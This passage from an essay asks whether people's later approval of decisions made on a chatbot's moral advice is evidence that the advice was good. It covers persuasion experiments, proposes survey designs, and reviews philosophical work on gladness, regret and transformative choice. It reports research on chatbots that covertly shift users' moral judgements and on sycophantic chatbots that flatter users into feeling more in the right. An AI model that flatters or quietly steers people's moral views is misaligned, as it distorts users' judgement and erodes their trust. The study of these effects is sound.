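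| Average rating of immorality (1–9) | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The shifts were still there after two weeks. Teng and colleagues say that they grew, but the change between the second and third ratings was small enough to be due to chance in both directions. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing with her and still like it as much as one that asks about cats.

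A more serious problem with the design is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to drift that way anyway, as Brehm allowed for in his experiment. The neutral conversations don't show how large the drift was, because they covered acts with both high and low ratings, and upward and downward drift would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Choosing the direction of the argument at random would have been a simpler safeguard, but they did this only for ratings of exactly 5.

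If the shifts are real, persuasion is a serious alternative to post-decision effects as an explanation for later endorsement. Nobody in the experiment filed a report or lost a friend, so participants had no decision to justify. Yet after two weeks, they still rated the acts on which the chatbot urged leniency two-thirds of a point lower, a shift about as large as the differences between participants' first ratings. The nurse could also endorse reporting at two weeks because of persuasion, and in that case would have endorsed it even if the report had got lost before it reached anyone.

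How long persuasion lasts is unclear. Teng and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which people who had adopted others' opinions dropped them within about three days. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to a language model shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns only temporarily. In the same experiment, participants wrote their own advice about a dilemma after discussing it with a model, and this advice resembled what their model had told them. The researchers also compared the advice with what the same model had told someone else about the same dilemma, to check that the resemblance came from more than the shared topic. People who have put a chatbot's reasons into their own words may later find it hard to tell whether those reasons were originally theirs.

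Persuasion can also make people more sure of a view they already had. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study led by Myra Cheng of Stanford University in which more than 2,400 people talked to chatbots that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less likely to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, and their approval rose before they took any action.

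Venerina and colleagues observed that some participants who heard other people's answers agreed aloud, then wrote something different on their own forms. The researchers think that those who heard an AI's reasons had genuinely changed their minds. If so, a nurse persuaded by a chatbot would give the same answer in private as in an interview, and anonymity would not reveal the chatbot's influence.

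### How to measure the effect of deciding

Some simple changes to a survey would isolate the effects of having made a decision. They would not remove the effects of persuasion, because advice that a person has read influences all their later ratings.

One check is to record people's criteria before they act. Before filing the report, the nurse would write down what would later convince her that she had been wrong, such as learning that her colleague had already reported the error himself, or that the hospital had dismissed him without a hearing. At six months, the interviewer would ask whether these things had happened before asking for her overall verdict. If both had happened and she still said she was right, she might have changed her standard to suit the decision.

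She might also have learned something she could not have foreseen, such as that the same drug had harmed a patient on another ward. A changed standard is therefore a reason to ask why it changed, but it does not prove rationalisation. The criteria are also more useful if someone can check them without relying on her memory. Hospital records can show whether her colleague had a hearing, but not whether she listened to him fairly. If possible, she should write the criteria before she opens the chat, because the chatbot may otherwise influence them too.

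Another change is to randomly assign people to rate their options either before or after acting. Subtracting each person's earlier ratings from their later ones would not work, because the choice-information artefact that Izuma and Murayama simulated would appear here too.

Suppose instead that 2,000 people have received advice but not yet acted. A random half rate the two options, reporting and staying silent, that evening. The other half rate them the day after they act or decide not to. Everyone then says which option they took. On a ten-point scale, the first half rate the option they went on to take an average of 2.0 points above the other, and the second half rate the option they took 2.6 points above. The 2.0 points reflect what people already thought, including whatever the chatbot had persuaded them of, and the extra 0.6 is the effect of acting or deciding not to.

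The comparison works only if the people who rate the options after acting do so soon. If they wait, they will have learned the consequences, and a good outcome is a legitimate reason to think better of a decision. Rating the options before acting could also make people more committed to one of them, so the researchers should check that the same share of each half followed the advice. The method measures only the immediate effect, because by six months everyone has acted and there is no group that has yet to decide.

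Developers should also survey people who declined the advice. In the first example, 35 of the hundred did not do A, and only 5 of them had leaned towards it. If the researcher asks all hundred whether A was right, and nobody has changed her mind, half say yes, so the 19 extra points from self-selection disappear. If 6 followers have changed their minds in favour of A, the figure is 56 per cent, and the 6 extra points are the effect of deciding.

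That figure may still be too low, because the people who turned the advice down also made a decision. If 2 of the 5 who leaned towards A but did B have come round to B, the total falls to 54 per cent, and the changes in the two groups partly cancel out. It is better to report the groups separately, along with what each person leaned towards beforehand. Luettgau's trial included people who had ignored the chatbot, which shows that researchers can reach them. A chatbot company would find this harder, because users who dislike the advice may stop using the product.

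In the most informative design, researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot that recommends reporting or one that recommends a private talk, then ask them months later whether they did the right thing. The researchers compare people by assigned group, whether or not they followed the advice, as Levitt did with his coin tosses. If 75 per cent in both groups approve of what they did, people would probably have endorsed their decisions either way, and the approval rate is little evidence of which advice was better. If 75 per cent approve in one group and 60 per cent in the other, the advice must have made the difference, though possibly because one course of action is easier to live with.

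Parts of such a study already exist. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes an experiment in which 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas, none of them their own, three times. On the second occasion, some discussed the dilemmas with one of two models that the researchers had given different moral outlooks, one of them utilitarian. Everyone answered again two weeks later. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. The researchers recorded what people did as a result and analyzed everyone in their assigned group. A study of moral endorsement would need the opposing advice of the first experiment and the real problems of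 the second.

The study would also have to use only dilemmas in which the developer thought either course defensible, since few ethics committees would let a developer give people advice it believed to be wrong. It would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 75 and 70 per cent approval. That is ten times the whole sample of the experiment with the morally programmed models.

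## When endorsement caused by a decision still counts as evidence

If researchers ran that trial and found 75 per cent approval in both groups, a sceptic might conclude that approving of one's own decision is never evidence of having decided well. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning, mostly about much bigger decisions than the nurse's, such as whether to have a child. They disagree about much, but their cases help to separate endorsements that are evidence of a good decision from those that are not.

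### The sceptical argument

Applied to the nurse, the sceptic's argument is:

1. Her decision to report caused her later endorsement of reporting.
2. If she had kept quiet, that decision would have caused her to endorse keeping quiet just as strongly.
3. If she would have endorsed whichever option she took, her endorsement cannot show which option was right.
4. So her endorsement is no evidence that she was right to report.

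The nurse's decision probably did cause her later endorsement, at least in part, but that alone does little to weaken the endorsement as evidence. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish has an opinion of it afterwards only because she ordered it, and that opinion is better informed than the one she formed from the menu. Likewise, the nurse's report could lead to an inquiry that uncovers facts neither she nor the chatbot could have known, in which case her decision would have caused her endorsement by teaching her something. The decision could also have caused it by giving her new attachments, or through dissonance, misremembering and fading regret. Only those last three clearly support the sceptic, since they might have led her to endorse silence just as readily if she had chosen it.

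The claim that the nurse would have endorsed silence just as strongly is empirical, and for many decisions such claims are false. In Levitt's coin-toss study, for example, people were more satisfied if the coin had come up for making a change. Even equal approval rates would not prove the claim for every individual. If 75 per cent of people approve after reporting and 75 per cent approve after keeping quiet, at least half would approve either way, but up to a quarter could approve only of reporting and another quarter only of silence. We cannot tell from the rates alone which group the nurse belongs to.

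The inference from "she would have endorsed either" to "her endorsement cannot show which was right" is nearly correct. If she would have endorsed either option equally, her endorsement can't show that reporting was *better* than silence, but it may still show that reporting was defensible. Suppose both options were reasonable that evening and she could have lived with either, but she would have been ashamed of reporting if her colleague had already reported himself. Her endorsement is then some evidence that she did not make a bad mistake, because she would probably have withheld it if she had. The likelihood ratio for a defensible choice over a bad mistake can therefore be well above 1, even if she would have endorsed silence too.

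The sceptic's conclusion does hold for someone who would approve of anything she had done, in any circumstances. So it matters why a person would have endorsed either option.

### Gladness that is reasonable but not evidence

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby could reason the same way. If she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she did, so she should conceive now. Harman assumes this conclusion is wrong and asks how the two arguments differ.

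Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, all things considered, rather than feeling happy. She sets aside gladness that is unreasonable, such as the contentment of someone on a drug that warps her perceptions, and gladness that rests on misleading evidence, such as that of an explorer who wrongly believes she has made a great discovery. The young mother's gladness has neither fault. She may know all the relevant facts and even agree that her life would have gone much better if she had waited. Yet she loves her child and does not wish that he had never existed, and Harman thinks this preference is entirely reasonable.

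Harman rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, and you will be no worse placed to judge then, you should have that preference now. She argues that which preferences are reasonable depends partly on whom one loves, and that changes. Before the girl conceives, there is no child for her to love, so nothing yet makes the later preference reasonable.

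The paper and baby cases therefore differ in the source of the gladness. Working on the paper is the better option, which explains both why Harman should do it and why she will be glad she did. The mother is glad because she loves her son, and she would love him whether or not conceiving at fourteen was wise. Harman concludes that expected gladness is typically a good reason to think an option right, though other facts can defeat that reason. She lists unreasonableness, misleading evidence, attachment to a person, and an inability to identify with who one would otherwise have become.

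The nurse's gladness could come from something like this. Suppose the hospital responds to her report by asking her to run its drug-safety training. She loves the work, and after six months she can hardly imagine being the nurse who said nothing. She has made no error, and her new commitment gives her real reasons for what she does now, but it does not show that reporting her colleague was right at the time.

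Harman adds that a person who doesn't know about a defeating fact can reason well and still reach a false conclusion. The nurse may never have heard of post-decision dissonance, so she may reasonably take her gladness at face value. A developer who knows the research has less justification for relying on the same gladness.

Harman also argues that two options aren't both reasonable just because people would be glad of either, though people tend to say "you can't go wrong" in such cases. If the fourteen-year-old waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too, but conceiving at fourteen is still a poor choice. Comparing the strength of the gladness doesn't help either, because the worse option can produce the stronger endorsement. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse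 off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of his not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence.

These cases differ from the nurse's statement because "I'm glad I did it" and "I was right to do it" are different claims. The young mother can consistently say that she is glad and that she should have waited. Harman thinks people often miss this. In her view, some deaf advocates who oppose giving deaf babies cochlear implants (devices that allow many deaf people to hear) assume that they can reasonably prefer their own lives only if those lives are the best they could have had. If an interviewer asked the nurse only whether she was glad, she might say yes while privately thinking she acted wrongly.

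The nurse's later verdict, "I was right", is a belief, and Harman treats beliefs differently from desires. Some philosophers accept Reflection for Beliefs, the principle that a person should now have the degree of belief she reasonably expects to have later, as long as she will be in no worse a position to know. Harman says this may be true even though the version for desires is false, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth does not change with whom we love. If so, the nurse's verdict deserves some of the authority that her gladness lacks, but only if she is at least as well placed to judge at six months as she was at the time, despite any errors of memory.

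### Does it matter that the preference depends on the choice?

The mother's gladness exists only because she conceived, and that dependence may seem to be the whole problem. Few people would object when a young person who cares nothing for old age saves for it. She is acting on a preference she does not yet have, but it will arise whether or not she saves. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* defends the idea that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation. Harman can accept this, since she denies only that later preferences always have such authority.

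Caspar Hare offered Harman a simpler diagnosis, that one cannot justify an act by a fact that depends on one's doing it. Harman replies with the opposite of a reasonable attachment, which she calls a reasonable aversion. Suppose the nurse ought to report, and reporting is better in every way she should care about. If she reports, she will watch her colleague fall apart and wish she had not, but if she keeps quiet, she will be glad she did. She would then prefer silence whichever option she took, so Hare's diagnosis would not rule out the reasoning "I'll be glad I kept quiet, so I should keep quiet", even though it would lead her to the wrong act.

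Harman leaves open whether reasonable aversions exist, and she finds no clear example. Being tortured seems a promising one, but it is hard to see how a mother who has to undergo torture to save her child could reasonably regret it. If there are no reasonable aversions, finding that people regret one option and endorse the other is good evidence about which is better, provided neither reaction rests on a mistake. Otherwise, the finding might only show which option is harder to live with.

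Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, examine the link between choice and preference from the standpoint of someone who has yet to decide. They ask what a person "subjectively ought" to do, meaning what she ought to do given her beliefs, whatever the facts. A hungry guest who doesn't know that the canapés contain botulism subjectively ought to eat one, though it may kill her. On some theories, what a person subjectively ought to do can also depend on what she believes she *will* do, a feature that Hare and Hedden call Decision Dependence.

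The nurse would meet it if she adopted the rule "do whatever you expect to endorse" and knew that she tends to endorse whatever she does. The rule would favour reporting while she expects to report, and silence if she begins to think that she will keep quiet, so her decision would be self-reinforcing. The rule cannot help her make up her mind, since it favours an option only once she expects to take it. Reflection for Desires has the same defect, and Harman notes that it applies only after the person has settled on a choice.

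Self-frustrating decisions work the other way, and the standard example is Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus learns that Death has predicted whether he will stay or flee to Aleppo, and will come for him tomorrow in the predicted city. Whichever city he expects to be in, he has reason to choose the other. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a procedure by James Joyce that leaves the man 50.05 per cent sure that he will stay and 49.95 per cent sure that he will go. He is then indifferent, because the small benefit of staying exactly offsets the slightly higher chance of meeting Death in Damascus.

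Philosophers dispute whether Decision Dependence is a defect in a theory. Fusco (2023) appeals to its consequences to defend causal decision theory, on which people should choose according to what their acts can be expected to cause. Whoever is right, the example shows that people can face regret whichever option they choose, just as they can face endorsement whichever they choose. The man will wish he had chosen differently whether he stays or goes, so his regret doesn't show that he chose badly. Some of the American parents in Botti's interviews may have been in a similar position, bound to blame themselves whatever they decided about life support. For people like them, regret is weaker evidence of a bad decision than it usually is.

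The question of what someone would have thought after the other choice may also have no definite answer. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, considers cases in which nothing settles what would have happened if a person had acted differently. Whether the nurse would have come to approve of silence might have depended on chance events, such as whether another patient fell ill. But for the evidence to count, we need only know how likely she would have been to approve, which we can estimate roughly from groups of similar people.

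### Consent given afterwards

In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin uses later approval to justify overriding what people want now. He treats parents' restrictions on a child as a bet that the child will one day see that the restrictions were wise. The consent that justifies them is future-oriented, because it depends on what the child will come to welcome.

A restriction can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells a story by A. J. Liebling about an old circus clown whose father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Howard argues that even if the father had predicted this gratitude, it would not have justified what he did.

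Dworkin's defenders can say that a child's later approval counts because he has become able to judge, and that approval drilled into him doesn't count. That reply works better for brainwashing than for the case of the clown, who was an adult and may have been thinking as clearly as anyone else. Howard's answer is that the father considered only one future. Later attitudes can help to justify a decision only if we compare the attitudes in all the relevant possible futures. A son with sound legs would presumably have been glad that his father had left them alone.

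Howard therefore agrees with Harman that expected gladness can mislead, but disagrees about why. Harman thinks parents who reject a cochlear implant because they will be glad they did are wrong, partly because she thinks being deaf is worse than being hearing. Howard, like many deaf people, doubts that deafness is worse, and thinks the parents may be making the right choice for a bad reason. She thinks "we'll be glad we chose the implant" is an equally bad argument. Harman can reply that she needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not *required* to prefer deafness for their baby to refute Reflection for Desires, and that the fourteen-year-old's case makes her point without mentioning deafness. Howard's approach has the advantage that people can use it to judge moral advice without first agreeing on which option was better.

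She also argues that "he'll be glad I did it" supports at most the conclusion that it is acceptable to treat *him* that way. John, for example, may be delighted by a surprise birthday party that ruins the dinner his husband had planned. The nurse did not need a parent to decide for her, but a developer might reason like a parent and steer users towards the option they will be happiest to have taken. Even if the nurse's later approval made that an acceptable way to treat her, it would not make the report an acceptable way to treat her colleague, and it would not settle his claims or those of the patients.

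### Choices that change what the chooser values

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that people can't make some choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would value it. They may be unable to imagine an experience until they have it, and the experience may also change what they care about. One of her examples is the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has taken it recommends it, but becoming vampires changed their tastes, so it is unclear what their enthusiasm should mean to a human. Paul thinks that having a child can be similar. A person choosing rationally might have to ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like, since she can't know beforehand whether she will like it.

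Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are unimaginable in this way. Even if they were, she argues, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what others tell her about the value of these experiences. She then considers an objection that her own earlier work strengthens: parents who are asked whether having children was worthwhile may consult their gladness that their children exist, which would be reasonable whether or not having them was worthwhile. Asking people who followed a chatbot's advice whether they were right runs the same risk.

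Richard Pettigrew thinks ordinary decision theory can handle Paul's cases. Someone who doesn't know how much she would value an outcome can treat its value as uncertain and use the experience of people like her to estimate how likely each possible value is. For choices that change a person's values, he proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that she weigh the values of her past, present and future selves together.

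Suppose, with simplified and invented numbers, that the nurse now values reporting at 4 out of 10 and silence at 5, and that she would value whichever she chose at 8 afterward. If her present and future selves count equally, reporting averages 6 and silence 6.5. Her future approval adds the same amount to both, so only her present preference separates them. If she would instead value reporting at 10 after choosing it, reporting would average 7 and rank above silence.

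Paul's defenders can object that this extra approval might come from the change itself, and that the sum doesn't distinguish a nurse who learned something from one who talked herself into approving of her choice. Pettigrew can answer that he is addressing how to choose when one's values will change, and that a later self's values still matter to that self, however she acquired them. This is a fair reply about choosing, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the later values as evidence that the choice was right, because a reason to give weight to a person's future satisfaction is not a reason to trust her future judgement.

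Schroeder (2018), in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, offers another reason to care about later verdicts without treating them as evidence. He attributes the role of anticipated regret in major life decisions to the importance of narrative in how people understand themselves. The nurse might value being able to tell her life as the story of someone who protected her patients, but if she had kept quiet, she might have been just as satisfied with a story about loyalty.

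### A test with two questions

These disputes leave two questions about any later endorsement. Would the person have endorsed the other choice too, and did her view change because she learned something or only because she had decided? Kanwal and Tran similarly want AI-influenced changes in people's values to be "epistemically grounded" as well as endorsed on reflection.

| Would she have endorsed the other choice? | What changed her view | What the endorsement shows |
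|---|---|---|
| No | Learning something | Good evidence for the decision, if what she learned is accurate and relevant |
| No | Only having decided | Weak evidence, since one choice may simply be easier to live with |
| Yes | Learning something | Depends on whether she would still endorse the other choice if she knew the same facts |
| Yes | Only having decided | Nothing beyond what her judgement was worth on the day |

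The third row is needed because a decision can determine what a person finds out. Suppose the hospital's inquiry finds that the nurse's colleague had given the wrong dose on five other occasions, and at six months she says she was right to report him. If she had kept quiet, nobody would have looked at the records, and she might have been equally content with her silence. Judged by the first question alone, her endorsement would be dismissed. But if she had kept quiet, she would not have known about the other five errors, and she would probably have changed her mind if someone had told her. Her actual endorsement counts for more because it would survive if the two versions of her shared what they knew, and her contentment with silence would not.

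An interviewer could ask her, "If you had said nothing and then found out about the other errors, would you have thought you were right?" Her answer would be a guess, and her decision may influence it, but this is still a better question than whether she would have been happy with silence.

Like the explorer's discovery, this one could mislead her. An inquiry might find errors in almost any nurse's records, so five is alarming only if colleagues with similar workloads made fewer. The errors also support the report only if she would have counted clean records against it. If she would have said "at least now we know" whatever the inquiry found, she didn't learn from the errors that she was right.

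The pattern is stronger evidence about her decision than about the chatbot's advice. In Hare and Hedden's terms, it helps to show what she ought to have done given the facts, but the chatbot could go only on what she had typed. If the chatbot told her that one nurse can rarely tell an isolated slip from a habit, and that reports exist partly to find out which it is, the pattern supports that reasoning. If it recommended reporting only because the rules required it, the advice turned out well by luck.

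Now suppose that the hospital acknowledges her report and files it, her colleague moves to another ward, and she learns nothing more. She was about 60 per cent sure that reporting him was right on the evening she did it, and six months later she is 90 per cent sure. No new fact explains the increase, and if she had kept quiet, her confidence in silence might have grown in the same way. The extra 30 points therefore have no value as evidence. Her original 60 per cent still counts as evidence because she reached it by thinking about the case, as the deliberation account of value change would allow, though the chatbot's arguments may have supplied some of that confidence.

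Part of the increase could still count as evidence in two cases. Hearing nothing is mildly informative if she would have heard bad news, such as her colleague losing his job. She may also have understood something without discovering a new fact. Perhaps she spent a week in hospital and realised how much she would want to know about an error in her own treatment. She could explain that reason to someone else, and it would have troubled her just as much if she had kept quiet. If all she can say is that she feels surer, an interviewer would learn more from what she thought on the night she filed the report.
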